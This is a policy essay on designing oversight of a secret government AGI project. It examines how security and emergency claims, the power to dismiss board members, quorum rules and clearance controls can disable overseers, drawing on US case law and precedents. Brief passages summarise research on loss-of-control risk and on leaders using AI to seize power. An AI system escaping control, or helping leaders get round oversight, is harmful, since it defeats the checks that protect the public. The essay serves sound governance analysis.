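# Designing oversight of a secret AGI project to withstand emergency and security claims

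## What these bodies are for and how an exception disables them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of cognitive work. A centralized AGI project would be a single effort to build one, run or controlled by a government. Private companies now build the most capable systems, so such a project would have to take over their work or crowd it out, and it would put much of the available talent and computing power under one chain of command. An oversight body is any board, committee, court or inspectorate that checks the project and does not answer to its managers. No state has yet tested such a body on a national AGI project, and the nearest evidence comes from existing secret programmes and past emergencies. Oversight is particularly difficult because a government can tell its overseers that the matter is secret or that there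 is no time, and either claim may well be true.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, made the best-known call for a project of this kind. Its annual report, quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralization is likely or wise, but gives reasons a government might want it. She cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable, without government help, to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Her second reason is that a single project could apply one set of rules for pausing, without fear that a less careful company would profit from the pause. This reason applies only to domestic competitors.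 Foreign rivals would remain, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects fear of being overtaken to tempt the project into accepting some risk of catastrophe.

Such a project might not need a new law to begin. The Defense Production Act lets the US President direct the supply of scarce materials and facilities and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that, read literally, the Act would let the President take so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts. This possibility complicates the design of oversight, because a project started without a new law would lack any board or reporting duty that such a law would have created.

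Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat a "US National Project" as one of four possible futures, and trace the idea to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They rate the risk of misuse by outsiders in that future as low, since few people would have the technology, but the risks of losing control of the AI, of war and of a lasting authoritarian order as high. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who would prefer an international halt, but the combination is plausible because restricting access to keep terrorists out also excludes most of the people who might object.

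### Classification, clearances and compartments

A classified document carries a mark that limits who may read it. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) according to how much damage a leak could do to national security. A reader needs a clearance, which is official permission to see information at that level, and must also need the information for official work. In most states the executive both grants and withdraws clearances. For the most sensitive programmes, officials add a compartment, a restricted list of people who may know of that programme. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who is not on the list may never learn that the programme exists.

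An AGI project would have good reason to use all of this, since anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have much of what the project had paid for. But the same permissions determine what an overseer can see, and the officials who issue them usually work inside the organisation under review or above it. The 2009 order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but anyone outside the compartment will struggle to tell whether they have done so.

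### Three proposals

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts to propose seven safety features for a US project. The central one is a board with legal authority from Congress, which would approve or refuse major steps in training and internal use at fixed checkpoints. Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities to their superiors at set thresholds. Any of them could halt a training run, though a longer halt would need more senior approval, and the President could also order a halt. An internal audit team would look for gaps in the project's risk management, a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and a dissent channel would let a worried engineer argue a case anonymously through a surrogate. Most of these features are meant to get bad news to the leadership quickly, and they would probably do that well. They would do less to restrain leaders who already know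 the bad news and want to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse counts the board as part of the project's leadership, alongside nominated executive officials, and she treats the concentration of power as outside her scope.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the danger that she sets aside, that a few leaders could use advanced AI to seize power because AI workers can replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse an order. They advise governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to "coup-proof" any central project. Where information is too dangerous to publish, they want the project to share it with many of its own employees, executive officials, expert bodies and several legislators from every major party, and to give independent auditors enough access to check that each redaction is justified.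 They also recommend strong independent boards and access to the AI itself for overseers. In one of their scenarios, a head of state places all frontier AI under a new agency on national security grounds, later stages a cyberattack that investigators blame on a foreign power, and uses it to invoke emergency powers. The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence of how likely such a coup is, but it shows how a leader could use a security claim to build the capability in secret and then an emergency claim to remove the remaining checks. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, though they expect some to survive if enough other powerful people have a stake in them.

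Forethought, the research organisation that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that governments will probably design a secret AGI project in response to a crisis, when people use whatever plan already exists. The post therefore recommends writing a template in advance, with boards that represent several interests, mandatory outside audits, sunset clauses (provisions that end a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it) and oversight mechanisms "that work under classification constraints". It doesn't supply the template or explain how such mechanisms would work, but some of its other ideas could serve as parts: complete logs of government AI use, automatic alerts to a court or congressional committee, and legal protection for people in secret programmes who speak to Congress. The argument about timing is persuasive,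 and it means that a design has to be short and specific enough to adopt during a crisis.

### Four forms of exception

A security exception is a rule or claim that lifts a duty because meeting it would harm national security. An emergency exception lifts a duty because there is no time to meet it. Lawyers can make these claims in four forms, and a drafter can guard against some much better than others.

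The least visible form of exception is exclusion from a law's scope. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. A project that stayed within those purposes would have no obligations under the Act. No official would have to invoke the exclusion, sign anything or give a reason, so there would be no point at which an overseer could object. The only opening for overseers is the word "exclusively", because the Act would apply to any later civilian use of the same system. The remedy for an exclusion is a separate law that names the project.

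A waiver is easier to see, because the law covers the project but names someone who may switch a duty off. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US Defense Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, might oversee an AGI project that took the form of a defence contract. The Inspector General Act gives the inspector general wide powers to investigate, but it also lets the Secretary of Defense block an investigation that touches on intelligence or other sensitive matters if the Secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then report the block to committees of Congress within thirty days. The drafter of a provision like this can specify who may waive the duty, on what grounds, for how long, and who must be told.

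An emergency derogation temporarily suspends a whole set of obligations. The standard model is Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". It permits only what the situation strictly requires, and the state must inform the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Some rights, including the ban on torture, stay in force regardless. This last feature is the useful one for an AGI project, which could have its own short list of duties that no emergency can suspend.

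A claim of constitutional power is the hardest kind of exception to draft around, because the President who makes it is denying that the legislature had the right to impose the duty. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court said that the President's authority over access to national security information comes mainly from the Constitution and does not need a grant from Congress. A President who refused to show an AGI project's files to a statutory board would very likely cite that case. Such claims sometimes lose. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the same court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. But Truman had seized the mills in public, so their owners could sue the next day, and nobody can challenge a seizure of power they have not heard about. An ordinary statute cannot abolish such claims, but can only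 make them visible and damaging to whoever makes them.

### Six effects on an overseer

The legal form matters less to the overseer than what happens next. Whichever form the government relies on, the result is usually one or more of these:

1. **Nobody tells it.** An overseer cannot ask about a training run that it has never heard of. Davidson and colleagues point out that a project inside government may not share information with the legislature by default.
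2. **Its members are not cleared.** They know that there is something to see, but an official withholds the clearance or keeps them off the compartment's list.
3. **Its members lose their posts, or it loses its quorum**, the number of members it needs in order to act. The executive can manage the second without dismissing anyone, by leaving vacancies open.
4. **Someone overrules it.** Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities. The Department of Energy must let the board in and must answer its recommendations, but it may reject them.
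5. **The decision comes before the review.** A board that meets monthly has no say over a step that takes an afternoon. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions the speculative possibility of an AI that improves itself drastically within hours or minutes, but ordinary haste is enough.
6. **The project ignores it.** The order stands, nobody contests it and the work goes on. This can be worse than an open refusal, because an official who overrules a board has at least put a name to the decision.

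Some of these failures can happen without an exception. Neglect can leave a seat vacant, and a badly chosen meeting schedule can make a review late. Invoking secrecy or urgency makes these failures easier to excuse and harder for outsiders to notice.

### The test of an operative body

An oversight body is operative if it can still learn what the project is doing, stop or delay a step, and tell outsiders, all without the cooperation of the official it is checking.

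The right time to ask these questions is after someone has invoked the exception, because almost any design passes before then. The condition about cooperation is strict. An inspector who enters the building on a pass from the project's director fails the first question, even if the director has never refused a pass.

When the Secretary of Defense blocks an investigation by the department's inspector general, the inspector general can learn no more through that investigation and cannot stop the project. But the duty to report the block to Congress still applies, so a few legislators learn that the Secretary blocked an investigation, though not what it would have found. The answer to the third question is therefore a partial yes. That is much better than silence, and it comes from one sentence in a statute, but it falls well short of what an AGI project would need. Telling outsiders is most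 useful when one of them can still act, and a warning thirty days after the release of a dangerous system would not undo the release.

### The United States in December 2026

American arrangements at the end of 2026 concern private companies. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team to test those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's own board, which receives the reports, including the auditor's. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, but *Recent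 Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Because the Accord imposes no legal duty, nobody needs an exception to depart from it.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Clayton leads it, and the other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. It reports to the President and his chief of staff. The announcement did not include any power to inspect, stop or publish anything.

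The Force has since become more active, but not much more like an overseer. It adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting began a period, ending about 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The members commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's science advisers and, by the White House's account, discussed no new laws or rules. One member is to build a system through which companies would warn the government early of breaches and hacks. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as a coordinator of the department's AI cases and its main contact with the Force. Reuters' *US administration officials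 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed dates at a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same January date.

The warning system, if it works, would let the Force learn something about private companies. The Force would not count as an oversight body for a project that the President ran, because it answers to him. Congress does not answer to the President, and it may soon be more inclined to investigate. Engadget, in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to investigate the AI companies' conduct over the past two years. Forethought had likewise argued that a Congress under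 the other party would have more reason to oversee the executive branch. Congress can call company executives and demand their papers when it investigates private companies, but an inquiry into a classified government project would initially depend on what the executive branch was willing to show.

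## Deciding where the body sits and who can dismiss its members

In the United States, where an oversight body sits in government now determines much of what it can do. Since 29 June 2026, it has been almost certain that the President could dismiss at will the members of any body with the power to give the project binding orders. A body whose members are protected from such dismissal can investigate, report or decide legal disputes, but it can't manage the project's checkpoints. Other constitutions allow a body to have both binding powers and protection from dismissal. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires a judicial commissioner to approve most surveillance warrants. The Prime Minister appoints the commissioners but can rarely remove one unless both Houses of Parliament agree. An American drafter has five main places to put the body.

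| Seat | Who appoints | Who dismisses | What it may lawfully decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board inside the executive | The President, usually with the Senate's consent | The President, at will if the board exercises executive power | Whatever Congress assigns to it, including binding orders |
| Inspector general of a large department | The President, with the Senate's consent | The President, after notice to Congress | What to investigate and report |
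| Agency of the legislature | Congress, or the President with congressional involvement | Congress | What to audit and report |
| Legislative committee | The chamber and its party leaders | The same people | Whom to question, which papers to demand, what to report |
| Panel of judges | The President and Senate appoint the judges; the Chief Justice can assign them to the panel | Congress, by impeachment | Applications and disputes that turn on a legal standard |

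An inspector general has the advantage of an office and staff inside the department, but works for the President. The Inspector General Act requires the President to give Congress thirty days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing one. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general without that notice. Judge Ana Reyes ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate those who had sued, because he could have given notice and dismissed them a month later. A notice rule like this one therefore provides at most a month's warning.

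The President cannot dismiss members of Congress, but their own leaders can remove them from committee posts. Speaker Mike Johnson replaced the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January 2025 without needing cause. A committee also cannot stop a training run by voting against it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber cancel an executive decision, so a binding refusal must pass both chambers and go to the President for signature. Congress may still require the project to report a planned step and then wait a fixed number of days. The Court accepted such rules in *Chadha*, and the wait gives a committee time to hold a hearing or start on a bill.

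Judges have the strongest protection from dismissal. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government surveillance, consists of sitting federal judges whom the Chief Justice selects, and the government needs their approval in advance except under an urgent procedure. But judges need an application and a legal standard to measure it against. They could decide whether the project had filed the safety evidence that a statute required, but not whether the next training run was wise. They would also have no staff to look for runs that the project had failed to mention.

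### The two rulings of 29 June 2026

For about ninety years, Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) to give members of regulatory commissions for-cause protection, meaning the President could dismiss them only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court sided with him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, that anyone else who exercises it is his subordinate, and that he can answer for subordinates only if he can dismiss them. Roberts counted the FTC's work of writing binding rules,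 deciding cases in-house and suing companies as executive power.

A board that approved or refused training runs inside a government project would probably fall under the same rule, and more plainly than the FTC, because the board would direct the President's own staff. Roberts also argued that undivided control lets voters know whom to blame. That is a serious objection to an unelected board that could stall a national project, but it depends on voters being able to see what the President has done, which they usually can't in a classified project. The FTC works largely in public, so this problem did not arise in its case.

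On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Lisa Cook could stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over alleged false statements in mortgage documents. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the majority read "cause" as implying unfitness for the office. The majority also held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. It upheld the bank's for-cause protection because the national banks of the early republic had also been free of presidential control, a precedent that an AGI board would lack.

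The procedure in *Cook* is still worth copying wherever for-cause protection remains lawful, because it slows dismissal and forces the President to show some evidence. It won't settle every dispute, because the majority declined to define "cause" fully (Semafor, *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*). A drafter who wants to rule out policy disagreement as cause should say so in the statute.

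### What the Court left open

Justice Sotomayor complained in her *Slaughter* dissent, quoted in the ABA Journal, that the majority's theory came with "necessary but undefined exceptions". American drafters now have to work within those exceptions.

Congress has the best chance of protecting members from dismissal if their body only investigates or advises. The Supreme Court accepted that some offices carry no executive power, and cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which had distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that merely help Congress to legislate. Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions, provided that it does not "foist those agencies upon the President". An inspectorate that examined the AGI project and reported to Congress could fit that description. Yet the same opinion, in criticizing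 *Humphrey's Executor*, describes investigative and prosecutorial powers as "quintessentially executive". The two passages are compatible if Congress may protect people who gather facts for legislators but not people who gather them to impose a penalty. That reading is plausible, but no majority has explicitly adopted it.

The Court also declined to decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. This probably leaves Congress little room, since the FTC also decides cases and that did not protect its commissioners from dismissal. Congress would have to create something that looked like a court, with opposing parties and a defined class of claims. Such a tribunal could usefully rule on whether the project may withhold a document from its inspectors, but it could hardly supervise a training programme.

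Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) interprets the opinion as leaving room for agencies of the legislature. However, the passage it cites doesn't mention them and uses the Federal Reserve as its example. The sentence about agencies that assist Congress better supports this conclusion.

### Why an agency of Congress cannot give orders

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, is the natural host for such an inspectorate. The President appoints its head, the Comptroller General, to a single fifteen-year term after congressional leaders recommend names. Only Congress can begin a removal, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a cause listed in the statute.

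In 1985 Congress passed a statute that required automatic spending cuts if the federal deficit exceeded a set limit. The Comptroller General would calculate how much to cut from each programme, and the President had to order exactly those cuts. The Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). It reasoned that interpreting the statute, deciding what cuts it required and binding the President to them amounted to executing the law, and that Congress could not give that work to an official it could remove. Defenders of the statute argued that Congress was unlikely ever to use its removal power, but the Court held that the power alone made the official subservient to Congress.

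If Congress put an AGI inspectorate in the GAO and banned any training run above a certain size without the inspectorate's certificate, the inspectorate would judge whether the project met a statutory standard, and its decision would bind the executive. This would repeat the arrangement in *Bowsher*, with training runs instead of budget cuts. Seating legislators on the inspectorate's board would not make the arrangement constitutional, because in 1991 the Court struck down a panel of members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports.

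An inspectorate in Congress could therefore learn what the project was doing and tell outsiders, but it could not itself stop the project from taking a step. A waiting period would partly make up for this. If the project had to notify the inspectorate and wait thirty days before taking the step, a critical report could reach Congress first. Congress would then have to act on the report, and the President could make that very hard by using the veto.

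### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the 9/11 Commission recommended such a body. It reviews counterterrorism programmes, many of them secret, and advises the President and Congress. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Its history since January 2025 is the closest recent precedent for what could happen to an AGI oversight board that only advises.

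On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and asked them to resign within two days. According to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025), they did not resign and the White House dismissed them. It also dismissed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. The only remaining member was Beth Williams, who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

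LeBlanc and Felten sued in February. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* quotes their allegation that the sole purpose of the dismissals was to "deny the Board a quorum" and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated civil liberties. On 21 May Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement. The statute did not expressly limit dismissals, but he inferred a limit from the board's design. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his reasoning that without this limit, members would be "beholden to the very authority" the board was supposed to oversee.

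The reinstatement lasted less than six weeks. On 1 July, three D.C. Circuit judges suspended Walton's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They held that Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to limit the President's power of dismissal, and that courts infer a limit only for bodies that decide cases. The privacy board only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten objected that their removal would leave the board unable to do its statutory work. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard a similar argument about the federal labour board and had still kept the dismissed members out.

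The D.C. Circuit then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. The case was back before a panel, which had not yet ruled, when *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on it on 17 November 2026. The members' lawyer argued that Congress showed it meant to insulate the board from presidential control when it took the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a clause from its statute. Under that clause, members had served at the President's "pleasure", according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). The argument is reasonable, but the members would not need it if Congress had replaced the clause with a sentence limiting the President's power to dismiss them.

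A victory would come too late for Felten. His term ended in January 2025, and the law let him stay for at most another year, so his time on the board ran out while the case was on hold. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but his return would give the board only two of the three members it needs. Cook kept her post throughout her case because no court suspended the order that protected her. An AGI project might pass through its most dangerous phase in less time than either lawsuit has taken, so a drafter should care at least as much about who holds the seat during the litigation as about who wins.

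The board still publishes reports. In October 2024, while it had a quorum, it adopted rules for working without one, and Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that its staff now publish under those rules. In April 2026 they issued a favourable report on Section 702, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Williams separately urged Congress to renew the programme, and Senator Ron Wyden told people not to "fall for" the report. But PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a later staff report, which found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity". The staff can evidently still criticise an agency, but there is no second member to dissent from Williams, and the public cannot easily tell which criticisms a full board would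 have added.

### The proposed AGI board and its nuclear models

Hastings-Woodhouse wants her AGI board to include civilian experts and to have binding powers from Congress. Her models are the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. She wants to combine binding powers with oversight of secret work, but Congress has largely split these between the two bodies. The commission can refuse a licence or order a reactor to shut down, but it regulates a mostly open industry and has almost no authority over nuclear weapons plants. The safety board oversees those secret plants and can only make recommendations.

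After *Slaughter*, the commission is a poor model for independence. It makes rules and issues binding orders, as the FTC does, so its for-cause protection would probably fail for the same reason. President Trump had already dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The safety board has a better claim to the exception for investigative and advisory bodies, but it sits in the executive branch, and the appeal judges in the privacy board's case gave no weight to a body's purely advisory role.

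Congress could write an explicit clause allowing the AGI board's members to be removed only for cause, and hope that a court would make an exception for it. If the court refused, it could strike out that clause and leave the rest of the statute in force, as the Supreme Court noted in *Slaughter* that it had done in earlier cases. The board would then keep its power over training runs, but the President could choose who exercised it. A compliant board could be worse than none, because its approval would still look independent. To prevent this, Congress could provide that the project's authority to train new systems lapses if a court strikes out the members' protection. Courts usually respect such instructions, though a President who claimed constitutional authority to continue would contest this one.

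A centralized project would employ many of the people who understand the technology, so a board of civilian experts would have to recruit from former staff, former competitors and academics who hope for access. Fixed pay and a ban on later employment by the project would reduce members' incentive to favor it. Congress usually caps the number of members from one party, as it did for the FTC, but this does not guarantee a bipartisan board, because the President does not have to appoint anyone from the other party. The privacy board's only remaining member is a Republican, which its cap allows.

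A more realistic version of Hastings-Woodhouse's board would split its work between two bodies. An executive board would have the power to approve or refuse, and Congress would accept that the President could dismiss the board's members. A separate inspectorate in Congress would have a right to see the same papers and would learn of each dismissal at once, so the President could not replace the board without Congress knowing.

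### Terms, successors and quorums

Staggered terms are the most familiar of several smaller devices that can make a body harder to empty. Federal Reserve governors serve fourteen-year terms, and Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) gives 2038 as the end of Cook's term. With seven seats on that schedule, a President who waits for terms to end can fill only about two in four years. But staggered terms don't prevent dismissal. The privacy board's members also had staggered six-year terms, and the White House removed three of them within days.

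Automatic successors would prevent a President from disabling the board by leaving seats vacant. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets the President put acting officials into many empty posts, but it excludes the members of most multi-member boards, so their seats stay vacant. At the GAO, the Comptroller General can designate an official in advance to take over if the top posts are empty, and Gene Dodaro led the office on that basis for more than two years from March 2008. An AGI board could have alternates whom the Senate confirms along with the members and who move up on the day a seat falls vacant. If the board were in the executive branch, the President could dismiss the alternates too, but he would have to dismiss them by name.

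If a quorum is a majority of the members in office, it shrinks with vacancies and a depleted board can keep working. Under that rule, however, Williams alone could exercise every power of the privacy board. On an AGI board with power to approve training runs, the rule would let a President dismiss every member except an ally and then get lawful approval from that ally.

Whether a fixed quorum is safer depends on whether the project needs the board's approval or may proceed unless the board objects. If it may proceed by default, a board without a quorum cannot stop it. Requiring approval would halt the project whenever the board lacked a quorum, which gives the President a reason to keep the seats filled. But a hostile Senate could then halt the project by refusing to confirm anyone, and in a real emergency the President might ignore the board altogether. Even an ordinary loss of quorum can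 last for months. The labour board needs three members, and National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026) reports that it had no quorum for nearly a year after a dismissal in January 2025. Its regional offices kept investigating some complaints and holding workplace elections, but nobody could issue the board's final decisions.

That experience suggests setting a separate quorum for each power. Any member of an AGI board, acting alone, should be able to enter the site, demand papers and warn Congress. Approving a training run should require a fixed number of members, however many seats are empty. The President would then gain little from reducing the board to one ally, because that member could not approve a run alone.

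Congress can also arrange for powers to pass to someone else when the quorum fails. Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) reports that the labour board, in its first published decision after regaining a quorum, said its regional directors could keep using their delegated authority if it lost the quorum again. Delegation keeps routine work going, but those directors belong to the same agency and are poorly placed to resist a President who has emptied the board. It would be better for an AGI board's powers to pass to bodies outside the executive. The inspectorate in Congress could take over its rights of inspection, though after *Bowsher* it could not take the power to approve. A panel of judges could take over any approval that turned on a legal standard. The transfer should happen automatically when a set number of seats are empty, so that no official has to declare that the quorum has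 failed. The people who receive the powers will also need their clearances beforehand, or they will have to ask the executive for permission to read the files.

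## Securing access to classified work

A board member whom nobody can dismiss may still be unable to see classified work, because the executive usually controls both the clearances and the compartments. An official who wants to keep a member out can leave her clearance application unprocessed, or clear her and then say that she has no need to know. This is easier for a President than dismissing her, because she keeps her seat and her vote, so there is no vacancy that a court or a newspaper might notice.

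### What *Egan* decided

In 1983 the Navy refused a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that refitted Trident submarines, citing old criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it had been right to refuse the clearance. Justice Blackmun reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that a board without expertise in secret work should not second-guess it.

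The holding is narrow, because it concerns how much review power Congress had given one personnel board. Blackmun wrote that courts are reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress can authorize review. But government lawyers usually quote his broader remark about the President's constitutional authority over secrets.

Lower courts have mostly widened *Egan*. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), a federal appeals court applied it to two Defense Department employees whose jobs the department had labelled sensitive, although neither involved classified information. Courts have been more receptive to constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA technician argue that the agency had violated his constitutional rights. In December 2025 a trial judge barred the government from enforcing a presidential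 memorandum that had revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. That order was preliminary, so a drafter shouldn't rely on it.

The Supreme Court has avoided deciding whether Congress can override the President on who sees a secret, which is the most important question here. In 1988 a trial judge relied on *Egan* to strike down a law limiting the secrecy agreements that officials had to sign. The Supreme Court vacated his decision a year later in *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* and told him not to rule on the two branches' powers unless he had to. A drafter who wants to rely on Blackmun's "unless" should therefore mention clearances explicitly, because a general right to "all information" would let the government argue that Congress did not mean to include them.

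### Two refusals and a success

During the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that looked for waste in military spending and could issue subpoenas. In 1943 it began asking about a huge land purchase near Pasco, Washington, for the Hanford site, where the Manhattan Project would make plutonium. On 17 June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told Truman by telephone that the plant belonged to a "very important secret development". Truman replied that Stimson would not have to say another word, and agreed to leave the site alone. Complaints about waste kept arriving, and in March 1944 Truman asked Stimson to let a representative of the committee look into them. Stimson refused. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, after becoming President.

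Stimson's claim was true, and it is hard to fault him for protecting the secret. But he also decided, without any outside check, that the complaints about waste could wait. More legal power would probably not have helped Truman, who could have issued subpoenas but chose not to. He lacked a way to examine the project without exposing it, such as through a colleague or investigator the Army had already cleared.

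The Justice Department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, sat inside the executive branch and was willing to investigate, but it lacked access. Early in 2006 it opened an inquiry into whether the department's lawyers had behaved properly in approving the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance of Americans' international communications. Its lawyers asked for clearance to the programme and were refused. In May the office's head, Marshall Jarrett, told Congress that he had closed the inquiry for this reason. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales testified in July that President Bush himself had decided to refuse the clearance. The administration wanted to limit how many people knew about the programme, but Jarrett pointed out in a memo that it had readily cleared the large team looking for whoever had leaked the programme to the press.

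The office reopened its inquiry in November 2007, after a new Attorney General had taken over and the lawyers had received their clearances. By then the government had moved the surveillance under court orders, so the refusal to grant clearances had delayed the inquiry until after the conduct under investigation had ended.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows that legislators can get much greater access. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the committee, with nine members from each chamber, and required the new Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme, to keep it "fully and currently informed". The commission had to volunteer information, so the committee did not need to know what to ask for. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to answer the committee's requests on the subject. Withholding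 information could damage an official's career. Senator Clinton Anderson accused Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the commission, of keeping information from the committee, and in 1959 helped persuade the Senate to reject Strauss as Secretary of Commerce.

Access to classified work did not make Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sceptical of nuclear programs. Its chairman pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and its members promoted nuclear power so reliably that critics doubted they were overseeing it at all. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. Wider access also created a security risk. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler took an overnight train and lost several pages about the hydrogen bomb from a history the committee's staff had written. An AGI project would cite that kind of accident as a reason to withhold material from overseers, who should instead be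 allowed to read it in controlled locations.

### Ways to write a right of access

Members of Congress do not need clearances because their office qualifies them to see classified information. The executive therefore cannot cut off a legislator's access by revoking a clearance. But it still holds the documents, and the law lets the President notify only eight congressional leaders of some covert actions. Congressional staff do need clearances, which is a serious weakness in overseeing AI because few legislators could make sense of a training log on their own.

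Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has a much stronger written right of access. Its 2019 statute overrides other Acts of Parliament and entitles it to timely access to any information a government department holds, including privileged legal advice, except cabinet confidences, which record ministers' deliberations. A short list of exceptions is useful because a department must show that a document fits one of them, and "national security" is not on the list. In an AGI project, though, the cabinet exception might cover the most important document, the record of ministers' decision to continue after a warning. Access has also been slow in practice. In its early annual reports, the agency complained of delays at Canada's signals intelligence service, where reviewers depended on the service's own staff to find records.

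Stationing inspectors permanently on site can reduce that dependence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at civilian nuclear power plants. Its rules require the operator to give them office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee, and forbid plant staff to announce that an inspector has arrived. An AGI inspectorate could copy this arrangement, with read-only accounts on the project's computers replacing physical access to the reactor building.

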